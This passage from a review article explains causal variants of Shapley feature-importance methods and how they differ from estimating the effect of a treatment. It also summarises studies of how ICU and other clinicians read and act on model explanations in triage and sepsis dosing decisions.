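These scores can change when a user declares that one feature causally precedes another, even if the first has no effect on the second. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two yes/no features that don't influence each other. The model outputs 1 when the features differ and 0 when they match. When the output is 1, each feature gets a score of 1/4. If the user declares that the first feature precedes the second, the scores become 0 and 1/2.

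Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change how the software fills in the missing features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Here *f*(*X*) is the model's prediction. When the software sets one feature, the features that depend on it change too, so a feature gets credit for its indirect effects. Heskes and colleagues tried this on bicycle rentals in Washington, comparing an October day with a December day, both at about 13°C. Marginal SHAP attributed the two predictions to temperature in almost the same way. The causal version also credited the season, since 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

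### From the score to the patient's outcome

Both methods explain what a model does with its inputs. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, instead explain an outcome that happens in the world. Their do-Shapley values replace the prediction *f*(*X*) with the real outcome *Y*:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

This change matters a lot for a treatment such as oxygen. A causal Shapley value can show oxygen raising the predicted risk, because the model treats a high setting as a sign of failing lungs. A do-Shapley value for death, calculated from a correct causal graph, could show that the oxygen is keeping the patient alive.

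Jung and colleagues tested do-Shapley values only on simulated data, where they knew the true contributions. Across three causal graphs, the estimated do-Shapley rankings correlated with the true ranking at 0.8 to 1.0. For conditional Shapley values, the correlations were −0.74, −0.28 and 0.52, so two of the three rankings tended to reverse the true order. Later work has made the calculation more practical, but *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) still assumes a known graph. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) also starts from a causal model, which may come from expert knowledge or a discovery algorithm.

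*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such an algorithm to learn the graph from the data. In one simulation, smoking and stress raised both the risk of lung cancer and the amount of coffee people drank, but coffee had no effect on cancer. KernelSHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it zero.

The zero correctly reflects that coffee doesn't cause cancer, but it misrepresents the model, which evidently used coffee. Causal SHAP multiplies each feature's score by its estimated causal strength, then rescales the scores so that they still add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. This shifts coffee's share to the other features. The resulting chart doesn't show what the model used. It doesn't show effects on the patient either, because its scores still divide up a prediction.

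On real data, Causal SHAP barely differed from its best competitors. Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, the AUC was 0.859 with both Causal SHAP and the conditional version of SHAP. For colorectal cancer, it was 0.627 with Causal SHAP and 0.626 with KernelSHAP. These gaps are much smaller than the variation between runs, and good predictors score well on this test whether or not they are causes. Raskutti and colleagues warn against this kind of comparison between methods that define relevance differently.

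### When a large breakfast seems to prevent diabetes

A feature can get a misleading sign when another feature depends on both it and the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, breakfast has no effect on who has it, and

$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrate} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}$$

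where diabetes is 1 or 0. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25. Suppose the units are grams and mg/dL, and a patient's glucose is 135. On the glucose reading alone, the chance of diabetes is 37%. Adding the size of the breakfast changes it drastically:

| Carbohydrate eaten | Chance of diabetes given both values | Ordinary Shapley value of carbohydrate |
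|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 99.9% | +31 points |
| 60 g | 66% | +15 points |
| 100 g | 0.3% | −18 points |

For the patient who ate 100 g of carbohydrate, adding carbohydrate first doesn't change the predicted chance of diabetes, because breakfast size alone is unrelated to diabetes. Adding it after glucose lowers the chance from 37% to 0.3%. The average of the two effects is about −18 points, so a force plot would show a large breakfast as lowering the risk of diabetes. The prediction is sensible, since the breakfast explains the high glucose and leaves little reason to suspect diabetes, but eating more would not protect anyone from the disease.

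Martin and Haufe's remedy is to set the other features instead of observing them:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)]$$

This replaces the bracketed term in the Shapley formula. Once someone has set the glucose level, it is no longer evidence about diabetes or breakfast, so carbohydrate adds nothing in either order and scores zero. Glucose keeps its score of +4 points for this patient. The scores no longer add up to the gap between the baseline and the prediction (here about −15 points), so a waterfall plot could not display them.

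In a hypothetical clinical version, shock replaces diabetes, lactate replaces glucose and a recent seizure replaces breakfast. Shock and seizures can both raise lactate, and we assume they are otherwise unrelated. If a patient with a high lactate has just had a seizure, a good model lowers its estimated probability of shock, and the seizure gets a blue arrow. A hurried reader could take the seizure for a reassuring sign, when it has only made the lactate harder to interpret. The cc-Shapley value of the seizure would be zero.

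An outcome such as death next week cannot have influenced today's lactate. The same distortion can still arise if an illness missing from the records raises lactate and later kills the patient, but then the graph lacks a variable that cc-Shapley needs.

The breakfast example also shows that "causal" methods can give very different scores. Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values still gave carbohydrate a misleading negative association with diabetes, because the model does use carbohydrate that way. Do-Shapley values gave both carbohydrate and glucose a score of zero, since neither causes diabetes in the simulation. The cc-Shapley values gave glucose a positive score because it is a sign of diabetes, so even a corrected score of this kind cannot guide treatment.

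In a second simulation, a high body mass index (BMI) raised the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values suggested the opposite, and cc-Shapley restored the right direction. Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. Where the distortion was strongest, observing a second feature usually changed the apparent importance of the first, while setting the second feature's value did not. In their only real dataset, which covered eight proteins, ordinary Shapley values gave one protein, PKC, a mixed or negative association with the target, while cc-Shapley kept the slight positive association that PKC had on its own.

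### What the user must already know

| Method | Question it answers | What the user must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | How much does a feature add to the prediction once its known causes are in place? | Part of the causal order |
| Causal Shapley values | How would the prediction change if someone set this feature and its effects on other features followed? | A rough causal order, and whether features of equal rank share a hidden cause or influence each other |
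| Do-Shapley values | How much does setting this variable contribute to the real outcome? | The causal graph, and that the data are sufficient to work out the effects |
| Causal SHAP | How much of the prediction should each feature with a causal path to the outcome receive? | That no hidden variable influences the data |
| cc-Shapley values | How is this feature related to the outcome when someone sets the others? | The full causal graph, with no hidden common causes |

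ICU data make these demands hard to meet. Users who compute causal Shapley values with the *shapr* software specify whether each group of related features is subject to confounding. Heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate influence one another and also share causes, such as infection and pain, so neither choice is fully right. A doctor may also see at a glance that a patient is frail when the record doesn't mention it. Frailty affects many readings as well as survival.

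None of the papers that introduced these five methods reports a test with ICU clinicians. Heskes and colleagues wrote that user studies were still needed to find out whether their explanations suit people in practice.

### Estimating treatment effects directly

A more direct approach is to drop the division of a prediction into shares and estimate what a treatment does. Let *Y*(1) be 1 if a patient would survive with ICU admission and 0 otherwise, and let *Y*(0) be the same for a stay on the ward. For patients with features *x*, the earlier formula for the benefit of admission becomes

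$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y(1) - Y(0)\mid X = x\bigr]$$

No one can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without a treatment. A randomised trial instead assigns treatment at random and compares the treated and untreated groups, which are alike on average. Trials usually report one average effect, but *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data* notes that many recent critical care trials found no average effect, and that an average can hide patients who respond much better or worse.

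A causal forest is a method for finding such patients. Its trees split people by how much the treatment changes their outcome, whereas ordinary trees split them by risk. *The High-benefit Approach* gives a simplified example in which a treatment reduces adverse events by 3 percentage points among women over 65 but increases them by 2 points among men with a systolic blood pressure below 140.

Causal forests have given mixed results in critical care:

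- *Differentiated effect of hypothermia versus normothermia after cardiac arrest by neurological status* applied them to two trials of cooling patients after cardiac arrest. Within each trial, the estimated effect on six-month mortality varied by only about one percentage point between patients, with no evidence that anyone benefited more than others.
- *Targeted therapy using polymyxin B hemadsorption in patients with sepsis* studied a treatment that filters the blood. In the fifth of patients with the largest estimated benefit, it raised 28-day survival by 21 points (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 35), against 1.4 points in the rest (−6.1 to 8.9). These figures come from the cohort used to build the model, where a gap is easiest to find.

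### The benefit of an ICU bed

Randomly sending critically ill patients to an ordinary ward would usually be unethical, so most evidence about ICU admission has to come from records. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, list the three standard assumptions for estimating effects this way. For ICU admission, they mean roughly the following:

- **Consistency:** the recorded outcome is the one that the care in question would produce, so "ICU admission" must mean much the same thing for everyone.
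- **Positivity:** every kind of patient has some chance of going to the ICU and some chance of staying on the ward.
- **No unmeasured confounding:** the records include everything that influenced both the admission decision and survival.

Positivity fails when doctors nearly always admit the sickest patients. Suppose a hospital had 200 patients with a systolic pressure below 70 and sent 197 of them to the ICU. The other three may have refused intensive care or been close to death already, so their outcomes are a poor guide to how the 197 would have done on the ward. Collecting another ten years of records from the same hospital wouldn't help much. A model will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from healthier patients.

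Unmeasured confounding is a problem even among patients who could reasonably have been either admitted or refused. *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients* compared 6,752 patients whom ICUs accepted with 1,449 whom they refused. In the raw data, admission was associated with lower hospital mortality (odds ratio 0.74). After adjustment for 35 characteristics, it was associated with higher mortality (odds ratio 1.25). Both results were statistically significant. A more likely explanation than harm from intensive care is that doctors admitted patients who worried them for reasons the 35 characteristics didn't capture. Whatever the explanation, an estimate that changes direction after adjustment is a poor basis for ranking patients.

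One way to deal with hidden differences is to find an instrument, something that changes a patient's chance of admission but has no other link with survival. *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care* (Harris, Singer and colleagues, 2018) used strain on ICU beds as the instrument. Two equally sick ward patients may get different care because one deteriorates when the ICU has free beds and the other when it is nearly full. The comparison is biased if a full unit also gives worse care. It also provides no information about patients so sick that doctors admit them however full the unit is, so the positivity problem remains for them.

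*Impact of delayed admission to intensive care units on mortality* similarly studied patients who had to wait because no bed was free. Delay was associated with higher mortality, and the patients' organ function worsened while they waited. These findings are consistent with a real benefit from prompt admission, though staff may have influenced who waited.

*Analysis of Benefit of Intensive Care Unit Transfer for Deteriorating Ward Patients* comes closest to the triage question, because it set out to assess benefit with a patient-centred approach. It studied ward patients whom staff in 49 UK hospitals had assessed for possible transfer. It excluded patients who died during the assessment and those with existing limits on treatment, so its results cannot settle some of the hardest triage decisions.

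If a hospital had a sound model of benefit, its importance chart could look very different from a risk chart. Suppose being 85 instead of 65 adds 20 percentage points to the risk of death both on the ward and in the ICU. Age would have a long bar on the risk chart but none on the benefit chart, because the two increases cancel, as Brockschmidt and colleagues explain for treatment effects in general. The bars on the benefit chart would not be treatment targets either. If patients with low blood pressure gain the most from intensive care, that is a reason to admit them, but lowering another patient's blood pressure would not make intensive care help that patient more.

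## What do clinicians want from explanations, and how do they read them?

A correct importance chart can help with triage only if doctors and nurses understand it. Researchers have mostly studied this by showing a prototype to a small group of clinicians and asking what they think. The findings are fairly consistent about what clinicians want from an explanation. There is much less evidence about whether clinicians understand the charts, because few studies tested this.

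### What ICU staff ask for

Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed four nurses and three resident doctors from an ICU in Bristol, England. The clinicians met in two groups for about 35 minutes and used two invented patients as examples. They had no working model to try, so they described an imagined tool. No consultants (the most senior doctors) took part. Much of the conversation was about when a patient can leave the ICU, which is part of triage.

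The staff wanted to see how readings had changed. One doctor said of deciding whether a patient is ready to leave, "it's all about the trend". A heart rate of 110 is good news if the patient was at 140 yesterday, but bad news if the patient was at 80. If a model uses only the latest reading, its importance chart can't show the difference between these two patients.

Clinicians also wanted to know what is normal for the individual patient. A nurse pointed out that a textbook blood pressure of 120/80 is abnormal for some groups of patients. Because SHAP's baseline is usually a dataset average, a reading that is normal for the patient can still get a long bar.

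Several participants asked for a short summary with more detail a click away, ideally inside software they already used. Two doctors liked the idea of grouping problems by organ system, so that a flag might show that brain and circulation problems were delaying a patient's discharge.

The staff disliked being told what to do. One nurse thought colleagues would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this", and a doctor preferred seeing a list of factors supporting discharge rather than just a conclusion. Another doctor worried that a list of three options might stop people from thinking of a fourth.

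The clinicians relied on some information that would be missing from most models' inputs. They wanted to see the patient from the end of the bed, and considered whether a suitable ward had a free bed and enough staff at the weekend.

*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) found that ICU staff also care about uncertainty. The paper describes the design of a screen for a tool that recommends ventilator settings. In an earlier questionnaire, future users reviewed 17 kinds of explanation and chose two to appear beside the recommendation: how certain the system was, and a warning if any input was highly unusual. Feature importance went on a second screen.

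Clinicians may also want help deciding what to do next. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on a system's output in their normal work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures.

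Clinicians outside the ICU made similar requests. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood measurements to warn of worsening heart failure. One nurse said the SHAP chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. A cardiologist said that an 83% risk meant little to him, but that he would call the patient at once if he knew the risk had increased tenfold.

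A standard SHAP bar chart meets only one of these requests, brevity. Developers could add trends, normal ranges and a measure of uncertainty without changing how they calculate importance. But recommending a next step requires evidence about the effects of treatment.

### Which displays clinicians prefer

Clinicians asked to choose between types of explanation usually prefer SHAP. In the German interviews, 12 of the 15 participants ranked it first, ahead of counterfactual explanations and simple if-then rules. They liked the bars and colours, which they could take in quickly. Ten of them found the rule, which used only two blood measurements, too obvious to be useful.

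*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the ALFABETO project, which built models to predict whether a covid-19 patient in the emergency department needed a hospital bed. Ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, watched a training video and then reviewed ten real cases each, all with a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the variables affect each other's probabilities.

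SHAP was the overall favourite, but the infectious disease specialists chose it 72% of the time and the emergency doctors only 44%. The emergency doctors chose the tree almost as often (36%). One of them said it resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors carry in their heads. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked both averaged 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree.

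The clinicians also rated whether each explanation was easy to understand and whether it helped them make a proper decision. Explanations that scored well on one question generally scored well on the other. However, Bergomi and colleagues had chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians agreed with the prediction in 86 of 100 assessments. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

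These were probably hard cases, and a "wrong" prediction was one that differed from what the hospital had done. The clinicians gave no opinion before they saw the prediction, so nobody can tell how much the explanations contributed. Still, the result shows that clinicians can rate an explanation as helpful for decisions while agreeing with many wrong predictions. One of the Bristol doctors had expected the team to "respectfully ignore" any suggestion that didn't fit the patient.

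A larger online survey of 206 clinicians compared three SHAP charts adapted to show changes over time: a force plot, a bar chart and a heatmap. The charts explained predictions from a model that used seven hours of data on ten variables to estimate which ICU patients might soon need a breathing tube. Clinicians considered the heatmap the most useful and the closest fit to how they work. Because they were answering a survey rather than caring for a patient, the result doesn't show which display works best on a busy unit.

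The study closest to ICU admission had very few participants. In *A machine learning framework for interpretable predictions in patient pathways* (2024), Zilker, Weinzierl and colleagues built PatWay-Net, a model that predicts which patients with symptoms of sepsis will go to the ICU, with an AUC of 0.73 on test data. Clinicians saw a dashboard with the patient's history, a short statement of how urgent admission was, the most influential variables, and graphs of how individual variables affected the prediction. All said the graphs helped them see at a glance what had caused the prediction, and all preferred simple plots because they usually have to act quickly.

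*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that only four clinicians took part in the PatWay-Net interviews. One of them thought the tool would be most helpful to younger colleagues with less experience of ICU admission decisions. It is hard to conclude much from four people's approval of a dashboard, especially when its developers conducted the interviews.

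Van Dort and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff and found that SHAP plots were hard to interpret. SHAP was popular in the German and Italian studies, but people can prefer a chart to two alternatives and still find it hard to read. Those studies also explained the charts first, and the German one had only seven variables, which may have made the charts easier to follow. In a children's ICU, a clinician looking at a display of death risk complained of "the mental gymnastics you'd have to do" at three in the morning.

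### Do clinicians understand the charts they like?

Most studies ask clinicians whether they understand an explanation but don't test whether they do. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, for example, participants rated a colour bar, a scatterplot and a chart of contributions about equally easy to interpret. Such ratings measure confidence, which can be high even when someone has misread the explanation.

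Some participants in the German interviews misunderstood the displays, even after a short introduction to each one. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". Haas and colleagues recorded some confusion about the SHAP chart, including its labels and units, among seven of the 15 participants. A brief explanation cleared up the confusion over labels and units, and most participants then called the chart intuitive.

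Six participants misread the counterfactual explanation, a table with three rows, each showing a different set of blood results that would lower the predicted risk. They thought the rows showed one patient's results over time. On a real ward, someone who made this mistake might believe a patient was already improving.

When the interviewers asked what the SHAP chart revealed about the accuracy or reliability of the prediction, nine participants answered positively. This is a problem because a SHAP chart, like a global ranking, doesn't show how often the model is right, though it can help a doctor notice an implausible contribution.

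Even a formal test may measure only shallow understanding. Jung and colleagues asked participants which variable had an importance of 80%, which anyone can answer by finding the right bar, without knowing what the 80% refers to. The survey on breathing tubes also used questions with right and wrong answers, so it provides stronger evidence about comprehension than ratings alone.

Harder questions would test what a reader infers from the chart. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a 43-year-old patient whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. A doctor might assume that age has about the same effect on the prediction for similar patients around 43. This can be wrong because in many models the contribution of age depends on the patient's other readings. A test could ask the doctor to predict the bar for age on a second patient's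 chart and then show the answer.

Some displays are harder to understand than they need to be. Zilker and colleagues describe a white blood cell count of 0.51 as "medium-high". This is apparently a value rescaled to between 0 and 1, whereas a laboratory would report the number of cells in a volume of blood. A doctor would have to convert the value before comparing it with a normal range.

### How explanations changed clinicians' rankings

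The study of explanation types by Brown, Oguss and colleagues provides better evidence, because it recorded what clinicians thought before and after they saw each explanation. Its model predicts death or transfer to the ICU, which is close to the triage question. The participants were 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who did not give a role, working in critical care and hospital medicine at two US academic centres.

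Each participant reviewed five patients. The researchers said that the model had identified the patient as high-risk, showed a table of readings over time, and asked for a ranking of the five features that most indicated the risk. The participant then saw three explanations, one at a time and in random order:

- an attribution explanation, with bars for the importance of each reading, calculated by integrated gradients;
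- a counterfactual explanation, with changes to the readings that would bring the prediction below the high-risk threshold;
- a rule-based explanation, with a list of conditions that would keep the prediction high even if most other readings changed.

After each one, participants could revise their ranking. On average, 0.68 features changed rank per explanation. Attribution explanations moved the rankings most, and they also received the best ratings:

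| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that changed rank, per explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| "It increased my trust in the predictions" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Positive written comments | 15 of 24 | 4 of 23 | 5 of 25 |

The three statements paraphrase the survey's wording, and their scores run from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). All the averages are between 0 and 1, where 1 means "I agree somewhat".

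An average of 0.68 could mean that most people made a small change or that a few people made large ones. Given the standard deviation of 1.30, at least 60% of the rankings did not change at all if no more than five features could change rank at a time. So most explanations had no visible effect on what the clinician thought mattered, but a substantial minority changed the rank of about two or three features on average.

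Explanations shown later for the same patient had less effect, and so did explanations for later patients. Perhaps the first explanation had already drawn attention to most of the features that the others highlighted. Participants may also have tired, since the survey took 48 minutes on average.

### What the changes in ranking mean

The researchers asked which features indicated that the patient was at high risk, not which features the model had used. Every feature the explanations highlighted was already in the table, so clinicians who changed their rankings after an explanation were apparently treating the model's weighting as evidence about the patient.

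That can be sensible, since a clinician looking at 13 features over many hours could easily miss a rising breathing rate that the explanation might highlight. But the clinician might also give more weight to a treatment setting, such as the oxygen level in the earlier example, without considering why staff had turned it up. Both changes would count equally in the results.

The study could not show whether the new rankings were better, because it had no correct ranking to compare them with. Clinicians also didn't make a decision about the patient. The results support the claim that explanations can change what clinicians pay attention to, but not Brown and colleagues' stronger claim that explanations "can improve clinicians' decision-making by highlighting important features". Brown and colleagues do warn that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong.

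The choice of patients limits the results further. The researchers took cases from the top 5% of predicted risk, altered some readings to raise the risk, and had an expert clinician confirm that the patients seemed realistic and high-risk. So the clinicians never saw an explanation for a low-risk patient or an obvious false alarm. In triage, a doctor also has to recognise when the model has flagged someone who doesn't need an ICU bed.

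Two aspects of the design could have affected how much participants changed their rankings, in opposite directions. The table showed only 13 of the model's 55 features, chosen because they appeared in at least one explanation. Participants were therefore already choosing among features the model had used in its explanations, which may have left less to change. They also never had the chance to revise a ranking without seeing a new explanation, so some of the changes may have been ordinary second thoughts.

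The clinicians who finished the survey may also differ from those who didn't. Of the 62 who started, 23 (37%) dropped out, and the analysis excludes them. If they left because they found the explanations confusing or tedious, the published ratings are too favourable.

The participants' preferences were much like those in the interviews. Thirty of the 39 wanted to see only the top few features. Just under half (18) wanted more than one type of explanation at a time.

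### Nurses and physicians

Before the cases, physicians rated the importance of having explanations at an average of 1.50 on the scale from −2 to +2, and nurses rated it at 1.0. Afterwards, the physicians' average rose to 1.89 and the nurses' stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians have more use for explanations because they diagnose patients and plan treatment, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols.

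But the study found no significant difference between nurses and physicians in how much their rankings changed or how much the explanations increased their trust or understanding. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest difference. There is therefore stronger evidence that the two professions value explanations differently than that they respond to them differently.

Other studies also report that physicians and nurses want different things from explanations. According to Brown and colleagues, *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) found that physicians looked for insight into the patient's condition, while nurses wanted information they could act on directly. Jung and colleagues tested their ventilator screens with four resident physicians and four ICU nurses. Both groups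 liked the first screen, which showed certainty and unusual inputs. The physicians also found the second screen, which showed feature importance, useful, but the nurses found it too detailed. These physicians belonged to a research group involved in the project, so they may have been unusually interested in how the system worked.

A hospital could show everyone a short summary first and put the feature-importance chart behind a button. A ward nurse deciding whether to call for help may need only the patient's risk, its recent trend and any warning about the data. The intensivist who then examines the patient has more reason to open the chart.

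### Do clinicians read importance as cause?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether clinicians mistake a feature's importance for a causal effect. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* lists this as a common misinterpretation of SHAP but does not measure how often clinicians make it. The available evidence is remarks from interviews and surveys conducted for other purposes.

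Some remarks in the German interviews sound causal. One cardiologist said the counterfactual table "shows which therapeutic paths we should pursue" to lower the patient's risk. But another interviewee warned that the table might prompt someone to give a blood transfusion to raise haemoglobin, which would be the wrong step. The internist pointed out that doctors cannot directly change NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain.

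These comments show that experienced clinicians can disagree about how to use the same explanation. We can't tell from the comments how common the causal reading is, partly because the interviewers asked whether the explanation offered guidance on how to act. Some practical uses of a chart are also reasonable. Another cardiologist said he would use the SHAP chart to investigate problems such as anaemia, and looking for the cause of an abnormal result is good practice.

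An explanation can be worded as an explicit causal claim. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, a 2026 paper on heart disease prediction, showed ten clinicians statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The model could support only the claim that the *predicted* risk would fall. The clinicians rated these statements 4.2 out of 5 on average, and one praised their "actionable guidance for patient counseling". They may have judged the advice using their own knowledge of cholesterol, so the rating does not show that they misunderstood the model.

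Developers can also slip into reading explanations causally. Zilker and colleagues warn that PatWay-Net's effects are correlations and should not be read as causes. But earlier in the same discussion, they suggest that doctors could intervene with "corrective treatments" if a patient's predicted chance of ICU admission rises after a certain medication. That suggestion overlooks the kind of confounding described above for vasopressors.

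A simple experiment could directly test whether importance charts lead clinicians to confuse prediction with cause. Researchers could give two groups of clinicians the same patient's readings and show one group an importance chart in which a treatment, such as fluid or oxygen, has the longest bar. They would then ask both groups what would happen to the patient if staff reduced the treatment. If the group with the chart more often expected the patient to improve, the chart would have led some of them to make this mistake.

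## Do importance explanations change clinicians' decisions?

An explanation can change which readings clinicians consider important without changing what they do for the patient. To measure its effect on decisions, researchers need to compare a model's advice alone with the same kind of advice plus an explanation. Three studies of intensive care staff did this and found that a list or chart of important features made little or no difference to decisions. In a fourth study, surgeons and physicians deciding on blood products moved further towards the model's advice when they saw SHAP values, and further still when the values came with a written clinical explanation. None of the four studies shows that explanations improved decisions.

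### Sepsis doses with and without a list of features

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied how ICU doctors treat sepsis, a later decision than whom to admit. They asked 86 doctors to read written cases and choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Each doctor completed 16 cases, the first four for practice, and saw different information from case to case:

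- the patient's data only;
- the data and the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients;
- the data and the doses recommended by AI Clinician, a research system that learned from the records of 17,083 ICU patients which doses went with better survival;
- the data, those recommended doses and a list of the five most important features.

Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could compare doses patient by patient. The table gives the average difference from the doses chosen by doctors who saw only the data:

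| Added information | Fluid (ml/h) | p-value | Vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI advice and feature list | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The advice clearly changed prescriptions, but adding the feature list had no measurable further effect. With the list, the shift in fluid was 5 ml/h smaller than with the advice alone, and the shift in vasopressor was the same. Doctors spent an average of 83 seconds on a case with the list and 79 seconds on one with the advice alone, so they can't have studied the list for long.

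The list could still have a modest effect. If the published standard deviations (83 and 60 ml/h) describe variation across the 24 patients, its true effect on the fluid shift could plausibly range from a decrease of about 45 ml/h to an increase of about 35 ml/h. The measure also ignores direction, because 50 ml too much and 50 ml too little both count as a shift of 50, so it shows that doses changed but not how far doctors moved towards the advice.

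AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the same doses for everyone in a group. The researchers ranked feature importance in an unusual way, by how close the patient's value was to the group's average, and showed the top five features. A feature could therefore top the list because the patient's value was typical of the group, even if that feature had little to do with the dose. Several doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible, and the ranking method may be one reason.

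After the experiment, doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 out of 5 on average, and consultants at 1.97. Neither these ratings nor the doctors' general attitude to AI correlated with how closely they followed the dose recommendations that came with explanations.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the list had so little effect. The advice alone may have persuaded every doctor who was open to it, the explanation may have been too basic, or doctors facing one case after another may have quickly formed a habit of using or skipping it. The data aren't enough to tell which of these reasons applies. There was also no correct dose to compare the doctors' doses with, so a larger shift would not have meant better treatment.

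### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the same system on newer records and asked 24 clinicians to think aloud as they used it. The group included 15 senior ICU physicians, three physicians in specialist training and six advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions. Each clinician decided whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged the fluid and vasopressor doses for four patients with sepsis.

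The patients came in random order, but every participant saw the displays in the same order. They treated the first patient without AI and the second with a written recommendation. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of the five features that had contributed most to the model's choice of patient group. For the fourth, a chart comparing five possible treatments replaced the SHAP chart. The researchers deliberately picked cases in which the model disagreed with what most doctors had done for similar patients.

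On seven-point scales, participants rated the system 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with text alone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.43). They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive (0.51 to 1.66), but their confidence in the treatment they had chosen did not change significantly. Because participants always saw the chart after the text-only case, some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the system.

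Participants' agreement with the model changed little. They chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no advice, a difference of about two out of 24 decisions per display.

The transcripts revealed four patterns behind that steady average:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
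| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and rejected, adjusted or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either accepted the advice whole or overrode it, mostly depending on how sure they were |
| Trust | 2 | Followed at least part of the advice in every case |

Negotiating could mean giving the recommended vasopressor but adding some fluid, or agreeing with the plan but waiting an hour or two to see whether fluid alone would work. The clinicians who negotiated rated the advice 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 2.8 for the others. Seniority did not seem to predict how clinicians responded to the advice. Both clinicians who trusted it were senior physicians.

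The negotiators used the charts as evidence more than the other groups did, sometimes against the model's advice. One clinician could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen would be a reason to give fluid instead of vasopressors, and went against the advice. Another had assumed that the recommendation was based on the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which wasn't on the chart, and described the extra mental effort of guessing the recommendation's basis. Participants also tended to rate cases as harder with the SHAP chart than with no AI, though this difference was not statistically significant.

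A SHAP chart is of limited use to a clinician who is negotiating with a recommendation. It could help clinicians decide how seriously to take the recommendation as a whole, but not judge the fluid and the vasopressor separately, because it explained the patient's group rather than the dose. The treatment comparison was better suited to that. It led one clinician to choose fluid instead of restarting vasopressors, partly because it showed that few doctors had done what the clinician was planning.

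The information a display shows can affect physicians' reasoning in ways that a study would miss if it only counted accepted recommendations. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) listened to 25 ICU physicians in specialist training as they used several displays, including one that listed a patient's most typical and most unusual features. Different kinds of information affected reasoning in different ways, for example by helping a physician resolve contradictory findings or consider another treatment.

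### A simulated ICU triage round

The test closest to ICU triage took place in Vienna during the covid-19 pandemic. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, 2023) gave 32 anaesthesia and intensive care physicians the paper records of 59 critically ill ward patients and four hours to assess them all. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival with ICU care, saw a computer's estimate, gave a second estimate, and then chose between ICU admission and palliative care.

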